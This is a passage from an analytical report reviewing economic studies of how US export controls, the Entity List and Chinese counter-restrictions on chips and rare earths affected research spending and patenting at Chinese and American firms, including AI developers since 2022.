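Firms didn't make up for the lost American goods by buying more elsewhere. Liu and colleagues didn't test why, but the rule suggests some reasons. BIS had considered whether products were available abroad when it decided which to drop from the rule, so those that remained were probably harder to find outside the US. The rule also applied to re-exports, so a European dealer couldn't freely resell an American machine to China. And many exporters couldn't tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might get them into legal trouble.

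Other countries may replace restricted US supplies more readily today. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied US measures against China's semiconductor industry in *Throwing sand in the chips* and found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. A firm that can switch to a Japanese supplier has less reason to develop its own equipment.

After the 2007 rule, firms did research to replace the missing imports and also patented more in unrelated technologies. Private firms account for the increase, although the sample had too few state-owned firms to measure their response. Firms that had exported before 2007 did more research and filed more patents. Those that had never exported became much more likely to do research but did not increase their patenting, perhaps because they were catching up with known technology.

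Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese companies that made the controlled products and sold them to the affected importers. These suppliers' patents in the controlled technologies rose by 361%, but this was an increase of only about 0.07 patents per supplier per year, from about 0.02. Their other patents and their research spending showed no clear change.

The evidence on suppliers is also weaker than the evidence on importers because tax records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the economists had to assume that the suppliers of 2014 were already suppliers in earlier years. Some may have won these customers after 2007 because they had developed a good substitute, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

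### How reliable the 49% figure is

Two thirds of the firms reported no research spending before 2007. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Liu and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, a similar transformation that is defined at zero. Its drawback is that when firms go from zero to some spending, the estimated percentage increase depends on the unit of measurement. The increase is real in either unit, but its exact size means little. If they had recorded spending in a unit a thousand times smaller, their coefficient of 0.395 would have grown by 0.036 × 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), to about 0.64, and the same data would have given a rise of about 90% instead of 49%.

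Before 2007, research spending and patents followed similar trends in the two groups, which supports comparing them. The results also barely changed when Liu and colleagues accounted for state ownership, market concentration and the tariff changes that followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

Two stricter checks gave less consistent results. In the first, the economists paired each affected firm with a comparison firm that had similar sales, staff, research and patents. Patents still rose clearly, but the estimated increase in research spending of about 10% was uncertain, with a plausible range from a 21% decrease to a 53% increase. In the second, they weighted the comparison firms so that their earlier trends matched those of the affected firms. The rise in spending remained statistically significant, but the rise in total patents did not. Both checks used far fewer observations,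 which likely made the estimates less precise.

Chinese firms might also have filed patents on technology they had copied. Since 2008, Chinese law has barred patents on anything already known abroad, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the patents that the authorities later granted, and found that these increased too.

*How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the findings as a warning that export controls may backfire. Wen also co-wrote the original study. The data support a narrower claim, that affected firms did more research but their sales fell by about 3% and their capital by about 6%, relative to the comparison firms. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research made firms more productive in the long run. They also didn't estimate how far the rule achieved BIS's aim of limiting China's military capability.

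### Research spending by firms on the Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, which restricted products, the Entity List restricts exports to named organisations, usually of nearly all goods and technology under US export rules. BIS rarely listed Chinese firms before 2018. By early 2026 the list had almost 1,100 Chinese entries, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026).

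BIS doesn't choose which firms to sanction at random, so economists can't measure the effect simply by comparing those firms with others. For example, Huawei's research spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before it was added to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022, but its growth slowed from 19% a year between 2015 and 2018 to about 12% a year. Whether the sanction raised or lowered Huawei's research spending depends on how much the company would have spent without it.

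Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that being placed on the US Entity List raised the research intensity of publicly traded Chinese manufacturers by 16.58% in the following year. They attribute the increase to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. The effect was stronger in state-owned firms and in firms whose executives had foreign experience.

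Research intensity, which is research spending divided by a measure of firm size such as total assets, can rise because a firm spends more on research or because it shrinks. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) therefore examined spending and assets separately. It matched sanctioned firms with others of similar productivity, capital, ownership and past subsidies, and found no clear change in research spending in the first year or the year after. Total assets fell by about 6%.

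If research spending stays constant, a 6% fall in assets raises research intensity by 6.4%, since 1/0.94 = 1.064. That is well under half the increase Hu and colleagues reported. The fall in assets also disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used a different estimation method. Shrinking firms can therefore explain only part of the disagreement. According to Hayakawa and Yang, Hu and colleagues also found an increase in absolute spending, but without correcting for how BIS selects firms. Such an estimate would be too high if BIS tends to list firms that were about to expand their research anyway.

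Albertson and colleagues found that sanctioned firms shrank much more. They studied 149 of these firms, some privately owned, using accounts from 2012 to 2024, and estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. They didn't measure research spending, but such a large fall in assets could make research intensity, measured as research spending divided by assets, misleading. A firm that lost 36% of its assets could cut its research spending by a quarter and still report an intensity 17% higher than before.

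The fall in revenue is surprising at first, because the Entity List limits what a firm can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products may become worse without American components, customers may avoid a sanctioned firm as too risky, or the firm may be unable to fill its orders. In the trade models, research is worth less to a firm that sells less, so a loss of sales on this scale should reduce research spending unless something offsets it.

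Subsidies are one possible offset to the controls. Hayakawa and Yang found that government support for sanctioned firms rose by about 23%, but only in the first year. The money went mainly to firms for which BIS presumes it will deny a licence. Firms for which it decides case by case built up inventories instead, probably because they feared stricter rules later.

All of these estimates combine the effect of the sanction with that of the Chinese government's response. The combined effect is more relevant to an American official deciding whether to sanction a firm, since Beijing would probably respond again. But it doesn't show how a firm would behave without government support. If a firm's research spending didn't change, the sanction may have had little effect, or it may have done considerable damage that government money then offset.

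### More patents or better patents

Hu and colleagues found that sanctioned firms devoted more of their resources to research, but the effect on their innovation output was small or negative. Export controls can lead firms to put more money, researchers and equipment into research without getting more new products, process improvements or patents from it, because research becomes harder without foreign components and partners.

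Patents are the most common measure of research output, but firms sometimes apply for them to win subsidies or please officials. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) covers 2,891 publicly traded Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023. Firms on the Entity List filed about 28% more applications for invention patents, the category with the strictest examination, but the share of their applications granted within 18 months fell by almost four percentage points.

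On average, about 9% of a firm's applications in the sample quickly become patents. If a sanctioned firm started at this average and filed 100 applications, nine would quickly become patents. After it was listed, it would file 128, but only about seven would become patents as quickly.

A quick grant is a rough sign of quality, because firms that urgently want protection can ask for faster examination and strong applications need fewer rounds of correspondence with the examiner. But the patent office also gives priority to technologies the state favours, so the measure partly reflects industrial policy. That may be why the decline in quick grants occurred mainly in fields the government doesn't promote. The decline was also mostly limited to state-owned firms. The share of applications granted by mid-2025, regardless of how long they took, also fell, by about eight percentage points.

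Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, found that sanctions reduced the number of patents from sanctioned Chinese firms by 9.9%. They used a worldwide patent database with about 28,000 Chinese firms that patent regularly, and compared sanctioned firms with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. When they gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, the drop was 14.0%, so the remaining patents were also less influential. They compared each patent's citations with those of similar patents from the same year, because older patents have had more time to collect citations.

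The decline in patenting came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After being listed, sanctioned firms worked less with American inventors and more with those in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Firms without earlier American partners filed more patents than before, including in high technology. The average effect of a listing therefore depends on how many of the sanctioned firms had American partners.

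Access to American engineers may also help explain why patents rose after 2007. The 2007 rule restricted certain goods, but Chinese firms could usually keep working with those engineers. The Entity List makes that harder because it covers technology as well as goods, and because American partners may want to avoid a sanctioned firm.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Firms and years | Comparison group | Main result |
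|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers, 2000–2013 | Importers of products dropped from the rule | Research spending +49.1%, patents +41.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Firms not on the list, without matching | Research intensity +16.58%, output flat or lower |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and IT firms, 2015–2022 | Matched on productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No clear change in research spending |
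| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Publicly traded manufacturers, 2015–2023 | All other manufacturers in the sample | Applications +28%, fewer quick grants |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that patent regularly, 2006–2021 | Matched on sector and patent history | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private firms, 2012–2024 | Firms in the same industries, adjusted for earlier differences | Revenue −58%, assets −36% |

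The findings conflict less when research spending is separated from research results. None of the three studies that measured research spending or intensity found a fall. The two Entity List studies that measured patent quality both found a decline, although they used different measures of quality. Both results would be consistent with sanctioned firms spending at least as much on research as before but getting less from it.

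The findings on the number of patents are harder to reconcile. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* reports a 28% increase, while Cao and colleagues found a 9.9% decrease. The studies cover different waves of sanctions. Cao and colleagues' main estimate is for firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019, while *Trading Quality for Quantity?* covers listings from 2018 to 2023, when Chinese firms had more warning and perhaps more state support. The comparison groups also differ. BIS tends to choose technologically strong firms, which may increase their patenting faster than the average manufacturer even without a sanction. Cao and colleagues removed more of this difference by matching firms on patent history, but their data end in 2021, which leaves little time for firms listed in 2019 to develop substitutes.

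The studies also define a sanctioned firm differently from the law. Hayakawa and Yang point out that a listing doesn't automatically apply to a company's subsidiaries or sister companies if they are separate legal entities, but they counted every publicly traded firm in a sanctioned group as sanctioned because they expected the whole group to respond. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* similarly counts as sanctioned all 14 publicly traded subsidiaries or holding companies of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker. If many such firms could still buy American goods, the estimated effects would be too small. This could be one reason why Hayakawa and Yang found a 6% fall in assets while Albertson and colleagues found a 36% fall.

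The studies also differ in how long they followed firms. Hayakawa and Yang followed them for no more than one year after the year of listing. In Albertson and colleagues' data, revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS had listed before 2020.

Missing firms could bias the results in the other direction. Albertson and colleagues found no effect on solvency, a measure of whether a firm can meet its debts. But they included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded any that collapsed or stopped reporting sooner. Of 1,227 sanctioned firms, 149 had enough data. Studies of publicly traded firms leave out private ones, including Huawei.

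Sanctions can also affect the unsanctioned firms used for comparison. Cao and colleagues found that unsanctioned Chinese firms in the same technology fields as sanctioned ones patented slightly less afterwards. Firms in fields that use those technologies also patented less, while firms in fields that supply knowledge to them patented slightly more. China's broader drive for self-reliance may have raised research at both sanctioned and unsanctioned firms. A difference-in-differences estimate leaves out any change that both groups share, so it can't show whether American policy raised or lowered Chinese research as a whole.

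### From machine tools to AI chips

The 2007 rule mostly covered production equipment and components, such as lathes, bearings and jet engines, though it also included computers and measuring instruments. A manufacturer that can't buy an American lathe can still pay engineers to design a substitute. But chip controls also make an AI developer's research more expensive, which leaves it fewer resources to find a substitute.

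The chip rules are also stricter. In 2007, American firms could legally sell the controlled products for civilian use, and BIS let some approved Chinese buyers import them without individual licences. The controls on advanced chips apply to civilian buyers too. A firm on the Entity List faces a wider ban than an ordinary Chinese AI developer, but it may be able to get American goods through an unlisted company. Using an intermediary is harder when the rule covers the whole country. Until late 2026, however, AI developers could get around the chip rules by renting chips abroad.

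Cao and colleagues found that listing reduced patents less in sectors where China was technologically closer to the US, and less among firms that already had many good patents. This suggests that a leading AI developer might cope better than a chipmaker that is several generations behind. But the developer's own strength may not be enough, because it depends on the chipmaker to replace American chips.

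AI developers correspond to the importers in the 2007 study, and Chinese chipmakers to the domestic suppliers. The importers innovated broadly, while the suppliers concentrated on the controlled products. If AI followed the same pattern, developers would look for better algorithms and new products, and chipmakers would work on replacing Nvidia's chips. However, the 49% increase is a poor forecast of how much more developers would spend, because part of it came from firms that had done no research before, whereas Alibaba and Baidu already did research when the chip controls began. Liu and colleagues' matched sample is a closer comparison in this respect, since 83% of its firms already did research before 2007. The estimated increase in that sample was about 10% and could well be zero.

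Patents may also miss much of what AI developers produce, since a developer can publish a new training method or keep it secret instead of patenting it. None of the studies separated safety research from other research.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the restricted Chinese firms. Cao and colleagues also looked at American firms in the sanctioned technology fields. They found no clear change in these firms' patenting overall, but a decline among those that had worked with Chinese inventors. This doesn't support the idea that protected firms do less research once a competitor is weaker. But the test is weak, because the American firms include suppliers and partners of the sanctioned companies as well as their competitors, and patent counts don't measure research spending.

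## Chip suppliers' research, and China's own restrictions

American chip suppliers and the AI developers protected by export controls have different reasons to cut research. OpenAI might spend less on research because its Chinese competitors have become weaker. Nvidia doesn't have that reason, because its Chinese competitors gain customers under the controls, but it loses sales that would have helped pay for research.

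Lost sales leave the supplier with less cash. They also make each project less profitable, because designing a chip costs the same however many the supplier sells. Suppose a design costs $1 billion and the supplier earns $10,000 on each chip before design costs. If it sells 150,000 chips, it earns $1.5 billion, and the design is worth developing. If export controls eliminate 60,000 of those sales, it earns only $0.9 billion and does better to drop the project.

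The loss is smaller if the supplier can sell the same chips to someone else. AI chips have been in short supply, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba may go to an American data centre at the same price, but a firm that makes phone components for Huawei can't count on another buyer.

The outcome matters to protected developers too. If chip suppliers do less research, compute will get cheaper more slowly, including for OpenAI and Anthropic.

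### Suppliers of firms on the Entity List

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report revised in 2025, examines what happened to American firms after BIS added one of their Chinese customers to the Entity List or one of two related lists. In the 20 days after such an announcement, the supplier's shares fell 2.5% relative to what general market movements would predict. The loss in market value was $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156.

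The $130 billion estimate covers additions to the lists between 2010 and 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* wrongly attributes it to the chip rule of October 2022, which applied to a whole country and wasn't one of those additions.

The economists also compared the suppliers' accounts with those of other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their workforce by 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its average level. Banks reduced term loans to these firms, charged them higher interest margins and gave them less time to repay.

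Revenue fell partly because suppliers avoided Chinese customers that BIS hadn't listed. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with these customers than comparable firms did, and started 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or that an unlisted customer would pass their goods on to a listed one. The suppliers didn't find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

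The study didn't measure research spending, and its other results give mixed evidence about it. Spending on plant and equipment showed no clear change, which suggests that firms kept to their long-term plans, which usually include research. But the firms also cut staff, and research budgets consist largely of salaries.

The estimates for revenue and staff may also be somewhat too high. If BIS had listed a supplier's customer several times, the economists kept the supplier only if the first listing caused the largest fall in its share price. This removed 17 of the 156 suppliers, some of which had probably lost little. With all suppliers included, the results were similar but less precise.

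Revenue rose at non-American firms that already sold to the listed customers, most clearly at firms in US-allied countries. For instance, Chinese firms bought more chipmaking machines from ASML, a Dutch company, until the Dutch government restricted those exports. An American control can therefore leave an allied supplier with more money for research, at least until its own government also restricts exports.

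### Did the suppliers do less research?

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary draft by economists at Peking University presented to the Chinese Economists Society, measures research more directly. It found that American suppliers of firms on the Entity List lost revenue and staff, but the share of revenue they spent on research didn't clearly change. If that share stays constant, research spending falls in proportion to revenue, so a supplier that spent $100 million on research would spend $91.4 million after losing 8.6% of its revenue.

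The draft's summary also reports lower profits. The closest measure in its results is cash flow, and the estimated average decline in cash flow was too uncertain to rule out no change.

The suppliers' patents became less valuable, and later patents cited them less often. The economists estimated a patent's value from how much the company's share price rose when the patent office granted it. This measures what the patent is worth to the firm, which depends on how many customers the firm can sell to. A patent on a phone chip loses value when Huawei can no longer buy the chip, even if the invention is as good as before. The drop in citations is better evidence that the research got worse.

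But the loss of Chinese customers may not explain the whole decline. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that patent values fell at least as much across all firms in the suppliers' industries as among the suppliers themselves. The share of revenue spent on research also fell across these industries, by about 1.5 percentage points. Either the sanctions hurt many firms that had no listed customer, or something else was hurting these industries at the time.

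The draft doesn't independently confirm the New York Fed's results on revenue and staff, because both studies identified suppliers from the same commercial database. Many of the suppliers in the draft entered the sample in May 2019, when BIS listed Huawei, and only about a third of them make semiconductors. The draft's results therefore apply more to firms that lost a telecoms customer than to firms that can't sell AI chips.

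### Research spending during the AI boom

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* is the only one of these studies that measures research spending after the October 2022 rule. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, classified the 30 chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which are based in the US and allied countries, as affected or unaffected according to what their managers had told investors. He then compared total research spending in the two years before a control with the total in the two years after it.

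| Control | Change at affected firms | Change at other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Listing of Huawei, May 2019: research spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Listing of Huawei, May 2019: patent applications | +21% | +12% |
| Chip rule, October 2022: research spending | +68% | +27% |

There was no patent comparison for 2022, because applications only become public after 18 months.

Schumacher concludes that there is no substantial evidence of harm to innovation. Research budgets certainly didn't collapse. But the firms that the 2022 rule affected were the ones selling chips and equipment for AI, and demand for AI took off at almost the same time, which Schumacher himself offers as an explanation. If the boom alone would have raised these firms' spending by 80%, for example, the actual rise of 68% would mean that the rule left their spending about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been (1.68/1.80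 ≈ 0.93).

The 2019 comparison is more useful here because the AI boom hadn't started. Spending rose equally in both groups, which suggests that losing Huawei did little damage to chip firms' research budgets. That doesn't fit well with the smaller budgets implied by the Peking University draft, although most suppliers in the draft aren't chip firms.

The choice of companies probably makes the results look better than they should. Schumacher used the index as of September 2024, which excluded firms that had lost their place by then, perhaps because they shrank. He also gave every company the same weight, so rapid growth at one small firm could raise the average considerably. He found no managers reporting that the controls had reduced innovation, but managers rarely want to tell investors that.

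Government support could also have hidden some harm caused by the rule. The CHIPS Act, which Congress passed two months earlier, set aside $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry.

### A simulated break with the Chinese market

In November 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors minimal chip controls, published a much more pessimistic estimate. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* simulates what would happen if American chip firms lost all their sales in China. American firms still sell many ordinary chips there, and the US government has licensed sales of some advanced ones.

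ITIF's baseline is 2024, when American firms earned $318 billion from chips worldwide, including $77 billion in China, and spent $56.2 billion on research. ITIF also models milder scenarios, in which these firms lose 50%, 25% or 10% of their Chinese sales. The 10% scenario is meant to represent Entity List restrictions.

| Share of Chinese sales lost | Revenue lost in the first year | Research lost in the first year | After five years | After ten years |
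|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $76.7 billion | $14 billion | $15.3 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $7 billion | $7.6 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3 billion | $3.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 10% | $7.7 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion |

The drop in research spending follows from ITIF's assumption about the share of revenue that firms spend on research. For the first year, ITIF uses 17.7%, the actual share in 2024, so a 24% loss of revenue automatically reduces research spending by 24%. For later years it uses 18.3%, the average share from 2015 to 2024. ITIF considers a constant share cautious because it expects firms to reduce the share as well when revenue falls. But a firm could instead protect its research budget by accepting lower profits.

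The simulation also assumes that American firms can't make up any of the lost sales elsewhere. Foreign competitors take over all of those sales, with South Korean firms gaining $20.6 billion and Chinese firms $9.1 billion. This assumption may be realistic for the analog chips in the total, which many companies make, but it is less realistic for AI chips while they are scarce. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown greatly even though licensed chips for China bring in only a tiny part of it.

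In ITIF's calculation, the revenue loss would be the same whether Washington banned the sales or Beijing stopped its companies from buying American chips.

*Collateral Damage* warns of a "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, less research to worse products, and worse products to still lower revenue. Whether this would go on indefinitely depends on how strongly research affects later sales. Suppose firms spend a constant share of revenue on research, and each 1% cut in research later reduces revenue by e%. An initial revenue loss of r% then grows to roughly

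r / (1 − e)

percent. If e is 0.3, an initial loss of 8.6% eventually becomes about 12%. The loss only keeps growing if e is 1 or more, which would mean that a firm could double its revenue just by doubling its research. Few firms can do that, so a larger but limited loss is more plausible than a spiral.

### China's limits on materials and American chips

China has restricted exports of materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. In July 2023, it announced restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produces about 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium. It added graphite, which is used in batteries, that October. In late 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it restricted exports of several of the 17 rare earths, metals with unusual magnetic and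 optical properties, and of magnets made from them.

During a trade truce in November 2025, China suspended the ban on exports to the United States until November 2026, along with broader rare-earth rules it had announced a month earlier. The truce left the April 2025 restrictions in place.

China also discourages purchases of American chips. In May 2023, it announced that Micron, an American memory chip maker, had failed a cybersecurity review. It barred Micron's chips from certain infrastructure projects and from companies that handle critical information. Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips to China, according to ITIF. China has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, design software and manufacturing equipment. In 2026, it allowed only limited imports of Nvidia's H200.

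*Collateral Damage* says that the ban probably contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue in its 2023 financial year. But that year ended about three months after the ban began, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

These measures don't affect American AI developers the way American controls affect Chinese ones. OpenAI can still buy as many chips as it can find and pay for. When Beijing keeps out Nvidia's chips, Nvidia loses revenue and Huawei gains customers, but Alibaba and Tencent also lose compute, so both governments are restricting the same Chinese developers' access to chips.

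The limits on materials could raise the price of hardware for American developers, but probably only slightly, because most products contain only tiny amounts of these metals. If a metal accounts for 0.1% of a product's cost and its price rises tenfold, the product costs 0.9% more to make. A shortage would be more serious, because a factory that can't get the metal may have to stop production.

In the two-lab contest described earlier, both labs' spending returned to its original level once retaliation made compute equally expensive for them. China's measures are far from making compute equally expensive, so American developers are still in nearly the same position as under a one-sided control.

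### What the 2010 rare-earth cuts did to research

China had restricted rare earth exports once before, and the effects on research are clearer because more time has passed. In July 2010, when China mined almost all of the world's supply, it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, during a dispute with Japan over a fishing boat, China reportedly halted shipments to Japan. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the metal. The World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China removed them in 2015.

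*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers the manufacturers that use rare earths. The economists calculated how much of each metal every industry needs, directly or through its suppliers, and how hard the metal is to replace. They then compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with those that didn't, before and after 2010, in the 50 largest economies.

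Outside China, industries that depended more on rare earths obtained more patents on ways to use less of them or none. An industry whose dependence was one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Daesung Electric, a South Korean company, patented a position sensor that works without rare-earth magnets and gave the recent price increase as a reason.

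Manufacturers adapted mostly by reducing their need for the metals, and new supply contributed much less. An Australian company's plant in Malaysia started production in 2013. The main American mine reopened but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and didn't restart until 2018. Alfaro and colleagues describe progress on alternative sources as slow and limited.

Whether scarcity leads to this kind of research depends on how easily firms can replace the scarce input. In a standard model of production, the share of a product's cost that goes to the input is

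s = θp^(1−σ) / (θp^(1−σ) + 1 − θ),

where θ is the original share, p is the new price as a multiple of the old one, and σ measures how easily firms can switch to other inputs. Suppose θ is 1% and the price rises tenfold. If firms can't switch at all (σ = 0), the share rises to 9.2%, so a method that saves a tenth of the input now saves nearly 1% of total cost instead of 0.1%. If they can switch easily (σ = 2), the share drops to 0.1%, and research into saving the input is hardly worthwhile. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that σ is well below 1 for rare earths in many industries.

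The same reasoning applies to AI developers that lose access to chips. If they can't easily substitute engineers for chips, scarcity makes finding methods that need less compute more valuable. But chips make up a far larger share of an AI developer's costs than rare earths do of a car maker's. Toyota could pay ten times as much for its magnets and still afford to look for a replacement, while a developer facing a similar rise in the price of compute might have little money left for research.

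The paper also doesn't show that manufacturers spent more on research overall. It counts patents rather than money and adjusts for each industry's total number of patents, so the result describes a shift towards research on rare earths. The economists' model reproduces this shift only if researchers are scarce enough that work on one problem takes them away from others. The surge in patents faded after 2015, once China had lifted the quotas. Companies that expect a restriction to end soon may not start this research.

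Chinese manufacturers were protected because they still had plenty of rare earths. Their patenting of ways to save the metals didn't clearly change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one abroad. After 2010, productivity grew more slowly in China's industries that depended more on rare earths than in its other industries, while the opposite happened elsewhere. This is some evidence that easy access to an input can make firms less inventive with it. But China was also cutting production at its own rare earth mines, so its manufacturers weren't entirely protected.

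### Measuring both sides at once

None of these studies measures research on both sides while both governments have restrictions in place. Liu, Ruan and Zheng cover Chinese and American firms under American sanctions only, while Alfaro and colleagues cover industries in China and abroad under Chinese quotas only. Adding the two sets of results wouldn't show the combined effect, because they concern different industries and periods, and a firm may respond differently when it loses a supplier and a customer at the same time.

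The New York Fed's data on company accounts end in 2022, before China acted against Micron or restricted gallium. The Micron ban came seven months after the American chip rule, and the gallium restrictions two months after that. Later data would be hard to interpret, because a chipmaker's accounts for 2023 combine the effects of American controls, Chinese retaliation and the start of the AI boom.

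## What AI developers have done since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first chip rule, so American and Chinese developers have been responding to the AI boom and the controls at the same time. The total spending in their accounts therefore doesn't show how much each has influenced it. Sudden changes in Chinese firms' access to chips give better evidence of the controls' effect.

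### Research budgets

Annual reports show that Chinese firms' research budgets grew more slowly than American firms' in the first two years after 2022. If the controls had quickly pushed Chinese firms into more research and let American firms relax, the Chinese budgets should have grown faster.

| Research spending | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (billion yuan) | 55.5 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 57.2 | +1% |
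| Tencent (billion yuan) | 51.9 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 70.7 | +15% |
| Baidu (billion yuan) | 24.9 | 23.3 | 24.2 | 22.1 | −5% |
| Alphabet (billion dollars) | 31.6 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 49.3 | +25% |
| Meta (billion dollars) | 24.7 | 35.3 | 38.5 | 43.9 | +24% |

Alibaba's financial year starts in April, so its 2022 figure covers the year to March 2023. The budgets include everything these companies develop, such as Alibaba's shopping apps and Meta's headsets. The Chinese firms were also recovering from a government crackdown on internet companies. The table therefore doesn't show that the controls reduced research, but it shows no early surge like the one Liu and colleagues found among importers after 2007.

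Alibaba's research budget later grew by 16%, to 66.5 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Revenue grew by only 3%, mainly because the group had sold two retail chains. Without those disposals, revenue would have grown by 11%, so the research budget grew only somewhat faster than the rest of the business.

Spending on AI models rose much more steeply. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports the model labs and the Qwen apps as one division. Adding the division's operating loss to its revenue gives a rough figure for its costs, which rose from 6.1 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 17.2 billion a year later. Part of the increase isn't research. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Tencent News report, says Alibaba blamed the division's larger loss in the September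 quarter on investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app. The growth came more than three years after the first chip rule, so it looks more like part of the commercial boom than a direct response to the controls.

Chinese start-ups grew quickly from a small base. Zhipu, a Beijing lab also known as Z.ai, spent 84 million yuan on research in 2022, 529 million in 2023 and 2.2 billion in 2024, according to its listing prospectus. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, and the company spent 1.6 billion yuan on research in the next six months. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised more than $1 billion in early 2024, much of it from Alibaba.

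DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the chip bans (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). But this may not be true of other start-ups. Chan's congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), attributes their shortage of compute partly to their having much less capital than American labs.

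### Data centres and the supply of chips

Companies record the chips and data centres they buy as capital expenditure, not research spending. Much of this equipment serves customers, but it also determines how much compute researchers can use.

Tencent's capital expenditure rose from 18 billion yuan in 2022 to 24 billion in 2023 and 77 billion in 2024. In November 2025, the company said it would spend less than planned that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips. It had spent only about 13 billion yuan in the September quarter. A year later, quarterly spending reached 81.4 billion yuan, up 527% (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

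Tencent's spending in the 2025 quarter was unusually low, so the percentage exaggerates the growth. Even so, Tencent spent more than four times its 2024 quarterly average. The first H200 deliveries came that quarter, in August 2026. One would expect this pattern from a limit on the quantity of chips, since Tencent spent less when it couldn't buy them and more when it could. But it may also have been stocking up before another ban, and its accounts don't show how much it spent on American chips.

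Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026 and 118 billion in the following six months. Its spending in the June quarter was 75% higher than a year earlier. Alibaba gave several reasons for the increase, including irregular purchasing cycles, more processors for AI agents and higher prices for chip components. If prices had risen by 20%, for example, 75% more spending would have bought only 46% more equipment.

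In 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, says in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling* that the company will exceed this. Alibaba also sold $10 billion of new shares in August 2026 to pay for computing infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. ByteDance is private and publishes no comparable accounts, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan for 2026, just over half of it for AI processors.

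The rental rule of November 2026 shows more directly how a restriction affects spending plans, because executives had to explain their response within days. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips in overseas data centres could account for about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so losing a third of it would slow progress by about 18%.

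Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer. The company expected no effect on its cloud business, because it could run existing models on a small number of Chinese chips. According to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026), Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and may also reduce its overall investment plan. But it intends to invest heavily in expanding production at its chip-design unit, T-Head, which it expects to supply most of its new AI compute after 2027.

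Alibaba first responded to the rule by considering spending less in total but more on its own chips. These are early statements to investors, and the company may revise them.

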